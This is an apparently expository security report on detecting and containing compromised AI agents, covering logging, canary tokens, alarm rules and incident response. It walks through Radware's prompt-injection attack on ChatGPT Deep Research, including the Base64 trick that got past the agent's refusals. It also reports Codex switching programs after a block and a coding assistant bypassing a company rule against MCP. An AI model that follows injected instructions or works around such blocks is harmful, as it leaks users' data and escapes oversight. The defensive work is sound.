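The researchers sent the victim an email about a company restructuring, containing instructions that could be hidden from a human reader with tiny or white text. When the user asked Deep Research to review the day's email, the agent read this message along with a genuine one from the personnel department. The instructions were to take an employee's name and address from the genuine email and add them to the URL of a supposed compliance website. The agent then opened that URL from OpenAI's servers, which sent the data to the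 researchers.

They needed several attempts to get this to work. The agent refused a plain request to send the data, and refused again when they presented the request as the user's own. They then found that the agent had a tool for opening web pages and named that tool in the instructions, which worked some of the time. Telling the agent to retry after failures helped, but the agent sometimes opened the page without attaching the data.

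They overcame the last obstacle by telling the agent to encode the data in Base64 first, supposedly for security. Base64 rewrites any data as letters, digits and a few symbols, so the name "Michael Stern" becomes `TWljaGFlbCBTdGVybg==`. With this change, the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests. According to Radware, the model encoded the data before passing the request to the software that ran the tool, so that software received only a harmless-looking string.

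The same trick would defeat a scanner that looks for exact canary strings. Searching for the encoded version of each string would still miss some copies, because Base64 converts three bytes at a time and the encoding depends on where the string starts within the text. A scanner should decode anything that looks like Base64 and search the decoded text.

Radware points out that a customer's web proxy, device monitoring and browser policies could not detect the request, because it never passed through the customer's network. The user saw nothing unusual on screen. The agent was also less restricted than a browser in where it could send requests. OpenAI limited which domains ChatGPT could load images from, but the researchers found no comparable limit on the pages Deep Research could open.

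The customer would have had the attacker's email, the finished report and perhaps a record at Google that OpenAI's service had read some messages, which it also does in every legitimate run. Radware recommends continuously monitoring whether an agent's actions match the user's goals, and it was recruiting testers for its own monitoring product. In this case, only OpenAI had the records needed for such monitoring.

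Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on September 3. The researchers published their findings on September 18, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

### What a vendor's audit records contain

After an attack like this, the customer depends on the vendor's audit records. These records can vary a good deal even between products from the same vendor, as Anthropic's do in late 2026.

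Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes how business customers can retrieve records of their use of Claude. The most widely available part is the Activity Feed, a list of events such as someone starting a chat. The sample entry contains the time, the organisation, the user's email address, IP address and browser, and identifiers for the chat and its project. An investigator could learn from such an entry who was using Claude and when, but nothing about tool calls or the destinations of outbound requests.

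Customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can also retrieve transcripts of sessions with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, these transcripts include prompts, responses and the content of web and MCP tool calls. A theft through a web fetch should therefore appear in the transcript.

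Some of these sessions run on the user's machine, so the company can compare the transcript with its proxy's logs. Others run on Anthropic's servers, where the transcript may be the customer's only evidence and might be incomplete. In two of the ReLeak attacks on Copilot, Microsoft's background systems sent the request after the model had finished, and a transcript of tool calls could easily omit such a request.

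In the beta release, the transcripts did not cover Claude Code on the web or Claude sessions that customers run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry.

A company that builds its own agent on Anthropic's API gets much less logged data. According to Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API*, the feed for these customers covers logins, account settings and other administrative events, but not users' exchanges with the model or the model's actions. If the invented company used Claude this way, it would have to record its own prompts and tool calls.

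Logging for these customers begins only when they enable it, and they cannot recover earlier activity, so it is best to enable it before an incident. Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* explains that in Enterprise organisations only one person, the Primary Owner, can turn the interface on.

Transcripts are also better suited to investigation than to instant alarms. The interface accepts 600 requests a minute from each customer organisation, so fetching transcripts for 20,000 sessions would take at least 33 minutes, and longer if a transcript needed several requests. Cowork and Claude Code can provide faster records by streaming events to a server the customer runs. Anthropic also offers "inference hooks", which send prompts to the customer's security server so that it can refuse any of them before the model processes them.

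"Audit log" can mean anything from a list of logins to the full arguments of every tool call, so a customer comparing vendors could ask each one for the audit record of a single web fetch.

### One log record, field by field

A company that runs its own dispatcher can decide what to record. Suppose the invented company's agent reads an email from a stranger, looks up a supplier and then sends the supplier's bank details to an address mentioned in that email. The table shows a record of that last step, with the matching names from OpenTelemetry, an open telemetry standard that many monitoring products can read.

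| Field | Example | OpenTelemetry name |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 December 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | Start time of the span |
| Session | `s-08817` | `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| User | `accounts-payable` | `user.id` |
| Tool | `send_email` | `gen_ai.tool.name` |
| Arguments | The recipient, the subject and a body with the bank details | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` |
| Destination | `ng-verify.example` | None that suits email |
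| Sources read earlier | Email 88213 (outsider), supplier record 0417 (internal) | No single field |
| Outcome | Sent | Status of the span |
| Trace identifier | 32 characters beginning `9f3c` | Trace ID |

OpenTelemetry calls the record of one operation a span. Spans that belong to the same piece of work share a trace identifier, even when different programs write them. An investigator can use that identifier to collect the model's request, the supplier lookup and the email in the order they happened.

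OpenTelemetry has a general field for the server at the other end of a connection, but for an email that server is the company's own mail provider, whoever the recipient is. The dispatcher should therefore extract the recipient's domain from the arguments and store it separately. For an upload, it should store the destination account or folder.

The list of sources is the most useful part of the record for distinguishing a theft from ordinary work. Thousands of the company's emails have a tool, a recipient and a body, but this record also shows that the agent had read a stranger's text and private data before it sent anything outside, which together meet all of Willison's conditions. That combination is common in a company whose agent answers strangers' mail, so an alarm would need more evidence. Once staff have some reason for suspicion, though, they can use the list to decide which email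 to open first.

The dispatcher can build the list by recording the identifier and origin of everything it adds to the context. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, each note should be stored with the origin of its source text. Otherwise an instruction that arrived by email could look like the company's own data in a later session.

OpenTelemetry's names for AI are still changing. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers calls to a model, gives their status as "Development". The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field that identifies the model supplier, 1.38 added details of tool calls, 1.39 covered MCP, and 1.40 introduced a span for retrieving documents. Version 1.41 requires the tool's name in the title of each tool span, so the example's title would be `execute_tool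 send_email`.

Products do not always use the same names either. Axiom, a log storage company, names the arguments field `gen_ai.tool.arguments` in its documentation, without the word "call". An alert that searches for one name will miss records that use the other and will probably not report an error. The company running the agents should choose one set of names, convert incoming records to it and test its alerts after every upgrade.

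### How much to store

If the invented company's sessions average 12 tool calls and each record takes 4 KB, the log grows by 20,000 × 12 × 4 KB = 0.96 GB a day, or 240 GB over 250 working days. At an illustrative price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing a full year of records costs about $5 a month. Services that make logs searchable charge more, but this is a small amount of data.

Logging every complete prompt takes much more space than logging individual records. A model retains nothing between calls, so the software sends it the whole context each time. If each tool call adds 4 KB, the prompt contains 4 KB of results after the first call, 8 KB after the second and 48 KB after the twelfth. These prompts total 312 KB per session, compared with 48 KB for the individual records. The yearly total rises from 240 GB to 1.56 TB, even without counting the system prompt, and most of it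 is repetition. The company can avoid the repetition by storing each message once and listing the message identifiers for each prompt.

Only 5,000 of the 240,000 daily tool calls are outward actions. Their records take up 20 MB a day, or 5 GB a year, so the company could keep those records for several years and delete the others after a few months.

Monitoring teams often save space by keeping only a random fraction of their traces. This works well for measuring average speed, but it would probably discard the traces of a rare compromise. Staff who read randomly chosen sessions would probably miss it for the same reason.

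### Sensitive data in the logs

The greater drawback is that the logs contain sensitive data. The example record includes a supplier's bank details because the agent sent them. A year of such records would itself be a valuable target for attackers, and some customers object to a company keeping their text at all.

One compromise is to keep the tool, destination and source identifiers for a long time, but encrypt the arguments and delete them after perhaps 30 days. Investigators would lose the exact text of an older theft but could still tell which records the agent had read. The company could also keep a hash of each account number, a short code calculated from the number, so that staff could check whether a particular number had left the company. The calculation should include a secret key, because a thief could otherwise try every possible account number until one matched.

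Privacy and cost are reasons to leave content logging off, but doing so has hampered investigations. In 2024 the security company Permiso described attackers who used stolen AWS keys to run models on Amazon Bedrock at the owners' expense. Bedrock saved prompts and responses only if the customer had turned on logging, so victims who hadn't could not see what the attackers had generated. Permiso found out by turning logging on and leaking one of its own keys. Software that follows the OpenTelemetry conventions also leaves out messages and tool arguments unless the operator asks for them, so a company can trace every tool call without recording what the calls sent.

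Recording content can copy secrets into places where nobody expects them. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, had such a bug in March 2026. If a customer's own safety check returned the whole request, the gateway logged it with the API keys in readable form. LiteLLM (2026) reports that the keys could reach its spending logs and OpenTelemetry traces, where anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them. The dispatcher should therefore remove known secrets before it writes a record, and staff should search the logs for any that remain. If a canary token turns up in the logs, the registry should list that copy too, as it does for backups.

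Logs also preserve the attacker's instructions, so an agent that reviews them is reading untrusted text and should have no way to send anything outside the company.

### The gateway as a target

A gateway is a convenient place to record prompts, but it also holds the API keys for every model provider the company uses. Attackers repeatedly targeted LiteLLM, one such gateway, in 2026.

The first major attack came on March 24, when someone used a stolen publishing token to put malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python software. The malware collected credentials and sent them to the attacker. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the files. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives LiteLLM's own estimate that the files were available for about 40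 minutes. PyPI's time is probably more reliable, since PyPI runs the index and breaks the time down into stages. PyPI also estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations automatically fetched the latest version.

Microsoft (2026) describes a different attack, on a LiteLLM gateway its operator had exposed to the internet. The intruder probably exploited known flaws to run commands inside the gateway, then read its supplier keys and database password from memory. With the password, the intruder copied the database tables that held model settings and the keys LiteLLM issues to its users. The intruder's program sent the data out in small encoded pieces and had three ways of making web requests, in case the gateway's defences blocked one. Microsoft advises companies to protect gateways as carefully as their most important stores of secrets, keep the management pages off the public internet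 and give each team its own key with a spending limit.

The second malicious release appeared on October 21. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that it was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The malware ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if no program used LiteLLM. It searched for cloud credentials, browser logins and the login files of several coding agents, and also tried to read the supplier keys in LiteLLM's database. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports about 49,000 downloads.

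LiteLLM later traced the attack to a master key in a configuration file that someone had put into a public repository in May. Staff noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled this one. On October 10 the attacker used it to enter an experimental LiteLLM system and take a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. LiteLLM had at first thought the attacker found GitHub tokens in the logs of one of its own gateways. It had seen Claude Code include users' tokens in responses, and a gateway that logs responses would store those tokens too.

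PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published within a set period, such as the last three days. PyPI removed both malicious releases within hours, so a three-day cooldown would have kept them out. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a scanner that identifies them.

A compromised gateway's own logs can't be trusted, so the company needs to record the gateway's outbound requests with a network proxy outside it. A gateway should contact little besides the model suppliers, its database and its monitoring system, so an unfamiliar destination stands out more than it would for an agent that browses the web. The October malware sent its data to a "healthcheck" address on a domain that used LiteLLM's name, so the list of permitted destinations has to specify exact domains.

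A decoy AWS key would have helped in October as well. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the cloud security company Wiz saw the attacker begin testing stolen AWS keys about four and a half hours after the theft. If a decoy on an affected machine had been among the first keys tested, Thinkst's alert would have arrived within about five hours of the theft, even if the gateway's logs showed nothing.

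## Turning records into alarms and acting on them

The invented company's dispatcher writes 240,000 records a day, so it needs rules to pick out the few that a person should review. Some rules provide strong evidence of theft when they match, but others usually match ordinary work.

### Four alarm rules

The most certain sign of compromise is a canary token in an outbound request. Before the dispatcher sends a message, a scanner decodes the text and compares it with the strings in the registry. The scanner should ignore spaces and punctuation inside numbers. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) tested a system that checks an agent's tool calls for decoys and unapproved values. Some attacks got past it because one model added spaces to bank account numbers, which made an exact comparison fail.

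Incoming text needs the same scan. If a stranger's email contains the fake supplier's account number, that number has already leaked, perhaps weeks earlier. If the agent then quotes it in a reply, an alarm on the reply would point staff to the wrong session.

A call to a decoy tool is slightly weaker evidence. It shows that the agent tried something no task requires, but the call itself sends no data out. In one of Rassul and Rashid's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini called decoy tools 52 times in 429 attack runs, but none of the attacks reached its goal. Staff who receive this alarm still have to check whether any data left.

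Another rule triggers an alarm when a session contains both private data and text from an outsider, and the agent then contacts a destination for the first time. The private data and the outsider's text can arrive in either order. An injected email may send the agent to look up a supplier, or may arrive after the supplier's record is already in the context. A rule that accepted only one order would miss half or more of these cases.

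The company also has to decide what counts as a new destination. If the rule relies on past traffic, an attacker can make their address familiar by sending a harmless question and receiving a reply. A list of approved addresses from the supplier records is harder to manipulate. Rassul and Rashid's system uses such lists for email domains, web addresses and bank accounts. They acknowledge that a thief who has the data sent to an approved contact would escape every check.

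trackr.live's *Indirect prompt injection in tool-calling agents*, an unsigned practitioner's post, recommends a simpler rule, which raises an alarm whenever an agent reads outside content and uses an outward tool in the same turn. It predicts tens of alarms a day for a company with about 100 users, falling below ten once the company exempts routine workflows, but it gives no data. At the invented company, almost every reply to a stranger would match. With the conditions about private data and new destinations, perhaps 1% of its 5,000 daily outward actions would match, or 50 a day.

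Retries can inflate that number, because agents often repeat failed calls. The post suggests grouping calls from the same session that have identical arguments.

The least certain rule flags unusual length or frequency, such as a very long web address or a burst of DNS lookups. A 10 KB document sent through DNS would stand out this way, but so would plenty of harmless work. A rule that flags the busiest 1% of sessions will flag 1% of them even on a day with no attack.

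Harmless agents can look like intruders. Sophos's *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examines alarms from customers' Windows computers over one week in June 2026. In one case, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, tried to download Python from its official site using a Windows program that attackers often misuse for downloads. When Sophos's software blocked the command, Codex tried several variations and then switched to another program of the same kind. Sophos notes that such switching used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script. A run of failed tool calls, which David C suggested might reveal an attacker early, is therefore weaker evidence of an attack than it might seem.

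The order of events can make weak signals more useful. Elastic, a security software company, describes a July 2026 case in which the number of programs started by AI agents jumped the day before clearer signs of an intrusion appeared. Such jumps are often harmless, so this one mainly helped establish the timing. The stronger evidence was a sequence in which programs started by an agent sent out credentials, opened tunnels to outside servers and installed software that would survive a restart.

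### Adding up slow leaks

An attacker can evade rules about length and frequency by stealing data a little at a time. If the agent reveals one character of a password per reply, no message looks unusual and the canary scanner never finds a complete string. To catch this, Chauhan and Revankar keep a running estimate of how many bits of a secret the agent has revealed during a conversation. Each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities.

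After each reply, a small trained model compares the reply with 17 sets of secrets, the real one and 16 others. It estimates how well each set fits what the agent wrote. If p is the probability it gives to the real set, the reply's score is

score = log₂(17 × p)

A reply that reveals nothing leaves p at 1/17 and scores 0. One that raises p to 4/17 scores 2 bits, and one that identifies the real set with certainty scores log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits. The system adds up the scores and compares the total with a budget, which was 10 bits in the main test. It removes suspicious parts of a reply when the total reaches 90% of the budget, and blocks the reply at 100%. If every reply scored 2 bits, the system would block the fifth.

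The total can signal a leak but doesn't limit how large it could be, because the method estimates the leak from below. More than 6 bits may have escaped when the score is 6. The underestimate is greatest for large leaks. A random 20-character key drawn from 64 symbols contains 120 bits, but a reply that prints the whole key can score only 4.09. Two such replies would total about 8.2, still under the 9 bits at which the system first acts. Chauhan and Revankar leave large leaks to their other detectors.

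In a small test of 50 artificial conversations, the running total did much better than checks on single replies. Most of the attacks it missed finished before the total reached the threshold. An attacker can also reset the total by starting a new session, unless the operator stores the total between sessions.

This is a serious gap for the invented company because each task is a separate session, so an attacker who sends ten emails gets ten fresh budgets. The company could instead count how many different suppliers' details the agent has sent to each outside address in the past month. An address that has received details of 30 suppliers is worth investigating, even if each email covered only one supplier. An attacker with many addresses could still stay under the limit.

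### How many alarms are real

When thefts are very rare, even an accurate rule produces mostly false alarms. Let π be the share of sessions that are compromised, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. Then

share of alarms that are real = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Suppose one of the invented company's 5 million yearly sessions is compromised. Suppose also that the company's canary tokens catch half of compromises, and that people or programs trip them by accident twice a year. The company would then receive an average of 2.5 alarms a year, 0.5 real and 2 false, so one alarm in five would be real.

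Now suppose it uses an anomaly detector, which flags sessions that differ from the usual pattern. If the detector catches 90% of compromises and has a 1% false alarm rate, it produces 0.9 real alarms a year and about 50,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 56,000 is real. Checking the roughly 200 alarms each working day, at five minutes each, would keep two people busy full time.

The table shows how the results change with the number of real compromises.

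| Real compromises a year | Token alarms a year | Share that are real | Anomaly alarms a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (one in ten years) | 2.05 | 2% | About 50,000 | 1 in 560,000 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 20% | About 50,000 | 1 in 56,000 |
| 10 | 7 | 71% | About 50,000 | 1 in 5,600 |
| 100 | 52 | 96% | About 50,100 | 1 in 560 |

The anomaly detector still has some value. Staff who read all 200 of its daily alarms would have a 90% chance of opening the compromised session, compared with 5% if they read 1,000 random sessions a day. But they would still have to recognise it after reading tens of thousands of harmless ones.

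The detector is more useful for supporting other evidence. If it also flags the session behind a token alarm, the chance that the session is compromised rises from 20% to about 96%. This assumes that false alarms from the detector and the token are independent. In practice, a confused but uncompromised agent might both touch a decoy and behave oddly, so the real figure would be lower.

A 1% false alarm rate is also optimistic for many detectors. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven published evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors scored a random hijacked session above a random harmless one 88% of the time, but they calculated that if only 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every real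 one. It flagged 19% of the harmless sessions in the test, a rate that would give the invented company 960,000 false alarms a year.

The result also depends on which harmless sessions the detector is run on. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of harmless ones that were harder to tell from attacks. Abbasi and colleagues advise security teams to check a detector's threshold on their own traffic before trusting its alarms.

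Buyers should also ask whether a quoted false alarm rate is per tool result or per session. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of tool results and a session has 12 of them, it will flag about 11% of harmless sessions, assuming the errors are independent. Rates also vary with the detector and the kind of text it checks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that a detector called ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails but 30% of harmless tool results in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. It would have stopped 69% of those tasks. Another detector, Horizon-Labs, flagged none of the same results.

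### Whether a token alarm is proof

Sellers and researchers often describe decoy alarms as nearly certain evidence of compromise. Munirathinam's claim that an alarm proves compromise, for example, holds only if nothing ever triggers a decoy by accident. Two accidental alarms in 5 million sessions is an extremely low rate, but if those sessions span a year with only one compromise, most alarms are still false.

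Tests cannot easily rule out such rare accidents. Rassul and Rashid ran 97 harmless tasks five times each and had no false alarms in 485 runs. Their 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate is 0 to 0.79%. With 5 million sessions a year, the upper end would mean 39,500 false alarms a year. Repeating the same tasks also gives less information than running 485 different ones. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 5 million, a tester would need about 15 million varied sessions without a false alarm, which is three years of the invented company's traffic.

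Helpful agents can cause these accidents. Thinkst tested its decoy MCP server with a coding assistant in an organisation that had disabled MCP. When the user asked about the server's tools, the assistant read the settings file and wrote commands to contact the server directly, which set off the alarm. No attacker was involved, but the alarm showed that the assistant had bypassed a company rule, which the company would presumably want to know.

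A token alarm is still very strong evidence. In the example, it raises the probability that a particular session is compromised from one in 5 million to one in five. The company gets only two or three alarms a year, so it can investigate every one as if it were real.

### When to block and when only to alert

Blocking makes sense when the expected loss from letting a message through exceeds the expected cost of stopping a harmless one. If one alarm in five is real, a company should block whenever a theft would cost more than four times as much as a delayed email, which it almost always would. Blocking on the anomaly detector's alarms would make sense only if a theft cost more than about 56,000 times as much as a wrongly blocked session.

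The invented company might therefore set these responses:

| Alarm | Expected number | Automatic response | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary token in outgoing text | 2 or 3 a year | Block the message and suspend the session | Investigate at once |
| Someone outside tries a decoy credential | A few a year | Suspend agents that can read the decoy's location | Investigate at once |
| Call to a decoy tool | Unknown until the tool has run for some months | Return an error and suspend the session | Investigate the same day |
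| Private data, outsider's text and a new destination | About 50 a day | Hold the message | Approve or reject it |
| Unusual length or frequency | About 200 a day | None | Consult it when another alarm sounds |

Suspending the session is safer than refusing a single call. The Codex example shows that an agent may respond to a block by looking for another way to finish the job, and an agent following an attacker's instructions could do the same. Suspension also makes it harder for the attacker to identify fake records by noticing which ones never arrive.

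Sophos has rules that block and silent rules, which record a match without stopping anything. A company can run a new rule silently for a few weeks to see how much ordinary work it would have interrupted, then decide whether it should block.

### The SANS and AWS guidance

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance on detecting and containing compromised agents, which AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published in September 2026. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Eric Johnson of SANS and three AWS specialists recommend starting with the riskiest agents and collecting at least 30 days of data on their normal behaviour before tuning the detection rules. Rules designed for human users work less well for agents, because an uncompromised agent can make many requests in quick succession.

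One weakness of this advice, Help Net Security notes, is that the riskiest agents keep running during the month when their rules are least reliable. A single month may also be unrepresentative. For the invented company, it would cover about 420,000 sessions but might miss the financial year-end rush of invoices. It would also have roughly a one in twelve chance of containing the year's real compromise, which the baseline would then treat as normal. Canary tokens need no baseline, so the company can use them from the first day.

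For that month, the guidance recommends denying every tool call unless a policy permits it. It ranks this as the most important protection because it works even when the model is following an attacker's instructions. The guidance also recommends that a person approve high-impact actions, however confident the software is that they are safe. Low-impact actions can run without approval when confidence is high.

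When an incident occurs, the guidance calls for containment on four layers at once:

- **Identity:** revoke the agent's credentials and suspend its sessions.
- **Network:** block its egress.
- **Tools:** disable its tools and freeze its state for investigators.
- **Data:** restrict access to data and record more detail.

Acting on one layer would leave obvious gaps. Cancelling an AWS key, for instance, does nothing to stop an agent from emailing supplier records.

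The authors recommend "circuit breakers" that automatically suspend an agent when it crosses a set threshold. AWS's *Agentic security*, a companion post, adds that some behaviour calls for immediate containment while other behaviour needs human judgement. If the invented company spreads its sessions over an eight-hour day, suspending the whole agent for two hours delays 5,000 of them. The company could tolerate the two or three suspensions a year that token alarms would trigger, but not the 200 a day that the anomaly detector would trigger.

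Containment can also cause damage. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2025) describes what AWS's incident response team sees when customers improvise: stopping an agent can leave half-finished work in other systems, and cutting off its database can take down a customer-facing service. He says such actions sometimes do more harm than the attacker. He recommends deciding beforehand how each containment option would harm the business and who has the authority to accept that harm.

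For the invented company, this means finding out what happens to an invoice when the agent stops halfway through checking it. If the agent has marked the invoice as approved but has not yet compared the bank details, the safe response is to suspend the payment too.

### Decoys that stop an attacker's own agent

Intruders also use agents to explore networks they have broken into, and these agents can work faster than defenders. Tracebit's newsletter *Context bombs* reports that attacking agents in its tests took a critical action in a cloud account within 14 minutes on average, leaving defenders about 8 minutes to respond. But an alert from a decoy AWS key can take up to 30 minutes to arrive.

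*Context Bombs* (2026) describes Tracebit's July 2026 test of a decoy designed to halt an intruder's agent as well as report it. Tracebit built an AWS account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack routes. It gave agents a low-privileged key and told them to act as authorised attackers, do as much as possible without destroying anything and stay hidden where they could. In some runs, one stored secret was a decoy containing a short text on a subject that AI safety systems often refuse to handle. The subject was a dangerous biological topic for the Western models and a politically sensitive one for the Chinese models. Reading the secret often caused the agent's own model to refuse, which stopped the agent.

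Tracebit scored 152 runs with five models. With the decoy in place, the share of runs in which the agent gained full control of the account fell from 57% to 5%, and the share in which it completed any attack route fell from 91% to 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 gained full control in 93% of runs without the decoy and in none with it. Every run that completed a route despite the decoy also raised an alert.

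The ordinary runs contained no decoys, and no runs used a decoy with harmless text, so the experiment can't show exactly how much of the effect came from the text itself. The difference is so large that the text probably accounts for most of it. Tracebit sells the feature and, as Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) notes, had not tested models with their safety training removed, which a determined attacker might well choose.

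Attackers may also adapt by skipping machines they suspect of being decoys, as attacking agents do in work that *Say Shibboleth* describes. The paper also describes two systems, AgentSnare and AgentTrap, that try to keep the intruder's agent busy with fake files or responses.

All of this concerns an agent that belongs to the attacker. If a company's own agent follows injected instructions, the company can suspend it directly and doesn't need to provoke a refusal. Putting refusal-provoking text among its supplier records could halt legitimate sessions whenever a search returned that text. Tracebit suggests choosing texts that affect only models the company does not use, and placing them where the company's agent is unlikely to look during routine tasks. An outsider could also use this technique against the company by emailing its agent a text that makes the model refuse to continue.

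### Following one alarm to its end

Suppose the invented company gets an alert that someone has tried the AWS key it planted in an old settings file. The alert does not show how or when they got the key, or what else they took. The agent may have sent the key out, but a thief could also have found it in a stolen backup or on an employee's laptop.

**Confirming the token.** The registry shows where the key was and that staff planted it on the first of the month, so the leak happened after that date. The alert includes the IP address from which someone tried the key. Staff check whether the address belongs to one of the company's secret scanners and ask the people with access to the file whether they touched it. Grafana Labs resolved several accidental alarms by asking colleagues why they had used the credentials. An unfamiliar address reveals little about the thief, who may be using a VPN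 to hide their real one. Grafana Labs also advises acknowledging alerts promptly, because Thinkst's service may otherwise group later uses of the same token with the first, and staff could miss an attempt from another address.

**Finding the session.** The dispatcher's log lists what the agent read in each session. Staff search it and find that the agent opened the settings file in four sessions since the first of the month. The agent sent nothing out in three of them. In the fourth, it read a stranger's email, opened the file and sent a message to an unfamiliar domain. If no session had included the file, the agent would probably not be the source, and staff would check backups, laptops and other programs with access.

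This step is unnecessary when the scanner finds a token in outgoing text, because the session being scanned is already known. The cause can still be innocent. For example, an employee may have asked the agent to email an auditor the full supplier list, which includes the fake suppliers.

**Staff should revoke credentials as soon as they find the session**, without waiting to understand the cause. They should cancel every real key in the settings file and any others that appeared in the session, then suspend the agent's sessions, block the unfamiliar domain and disable the email tool. They should then try each cancelled key to make sure it fails, which would have exposed LiteLLM's uncancelled key. They should also plant a new decoy and leave the old one active. Saul recommends keeping an inventory of every credential an AI system uses, with a named owner and the business function that depends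 on it, so that staff already know what each key is for when an incident happens.

**Staff need to identify the content that carried the instruction.** The stranger's email is the obvious possible source, but the instruction could have come from any outside text the agent read earlier. The post on trackr.live warns that tracing an action to its source often fails in long sessions, where the relevant document may have entered the context twenty turns before. Staff can test the email by replaying the session with and without it in an isolated copy of the system. They need to replay each version more than once because a model can respond differently to the same text. If the agent repeatedly leaks the key with the email and never without it, the email is very probably the cause.

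Some tools try to automate this tracing. Munirathinam mentions AgentWatcher, a 2026 research system that links each broken rule to the tool call or text that triggered it.

The instruction may also have spread beyond the session. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) followed a canary token through four stages in 950 agent runs: the model receives the injected content, stores it, passes it on and acts on it. The token reached every model's context, so the models differed only in the later stages. Investigators can look for the same stages in the company's logs. If the agent saved part of the email in its notes, the instruction could return in every later session, even after staff delete the email. Sophos compares such a note to a backdoor and recommends logging everything an agent writes to its memory.

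**Estimating what else was sent.** Once staff decode the recorded arguments of the outgoing message, they can see what the agent sent. Without this record, the company would have to assume that everything in the agent's context had been sent.

Staff then search all other sessions since the first of the month for the same sender, similar wording and the same destination. The search has to include sessions that never touched the settings file, because an attacker who sent one successful email may have sent others asking for different data.

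If the alarm had come from a fake supplier's account number, it could also suggest the size of the theft. With 20 fakes among 2,000 real suppliers, an attacker taking records at random would have to take about 70 to have an even chance of including a fake. One fake in an outgoing message is therefore a reason to look for many real records, perhaps spread over earlier messages, although an attacker who happened to ask for that supplier by name would have taken only that record.

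This work takes much longer than containment. Grafana Labs contained its 2025 intrusion within minutes of the alert, but the investigation lasted until May 12, which was 16 days after the attacker first got in.

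## Testing how many compromises the alarms catch

The alarm arithmetic assumed that canary tokens catch half of all compromises, but measured rates vary widely. Chauhan and Revankar alone report figures from 6% to 99%, depending on the kind of attack and what they count.

### What a token scanner caught

In their main test, Chauhan and Revankar compared a canary scanner, which searches the model's answer for planted strings, with several other defences. They used single-message attacks from four public collections and measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts.

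| Defence | Attacks caught | False alarm rate | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary scanner | 30% | 0% | 2 ms |
| Output filter | 55% | 8% | 50 ms |
| Input filter | 60% | 15% | 120 ms |
| Canary scanner and input filter | 82% | 15% | 122 ms |
| Full system without access to the model's internals | 71% | 0.8% | 14 ms |
| Full system | 94% | 1.8% | 16 ms |

The input filter screens text before it reaches the model. The output filter checks the answer for unsafe text or anything shaped like a credential. The canary scanner and the input filter tended to catch different attacks, so together they caught 82%. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have caught 1 − 0.70 × 0.40 = 72%. The pair also raised all the input filter's false alarms. At the invented company, a 15% false alarm rate would mean 3,000 false alarms a day.

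The full system adds a monitor that checks the numerical activity inside the model, before it writes anything, for signs that it is about to reveal a credential. Customers who reach a model through a supplier's API usually can't see that activity, so the 71% figure is more relevant to them. The 0.8% false alarm rate that goes with it would still give the invented company 160 alarms a day. The monitor has had only controlled tests, on open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Chauhan and Revankar have not checked whether a monitor trained on one model works on another.

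The same paper reports that the scanner detects a leaked token 99% of the time, even though it catches 30% of attacks. The 99% covers only cases where a planted token leaks in a form the scanner can recognise, while the 30% covers every attack, including any that took a real credential, altered the token or revealed no credential. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 attacks leak a recognisable token and the scanner catches 297. It has then detected 99% of the leaked tokens but about 30% of the attacks, and a perfect scanner would catch only three more. To catch the other 700, the operator would need a different kind of alarm, or more or better-placed tokens, since the chance of a thief taking one depends on how many sit beside the real credentials.

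The scanner did worse against slow leaks. Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each, with attempts to extract part of a secret in four to eight of the turns. The canary scanner caught three of the conversations (6%). Llama Guard, a model that screens text for unsafe content, caught 12% when it checked one turn at a time. The running total of leaked information caught 90% without any false blocks, typically at about the ninth turn, when part of the secret could already have escaped. With only 50 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for that 90% is about 79% to 96%.

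The most important limit on all these results is that the prototype does not check tool-call arguments, and the tests did not cover them. Even the 94% figure therefore does not apply to emails and web requests, the most likely routes for data theft at the invented company. Altered copies of a token can also get past the scanner.

If the company's tokens caught 30% of compromises instead of the 50% assumed earlier, its alarms would fall only from 2.5 to 2.3 a year, because most alarms are accidental. The share of alarms that are real would fall from 20% to 13%. The company could not learn its detection rate by counting alarms, so it has to stage its own leaks to measure it.

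### Clean and poisoned runs

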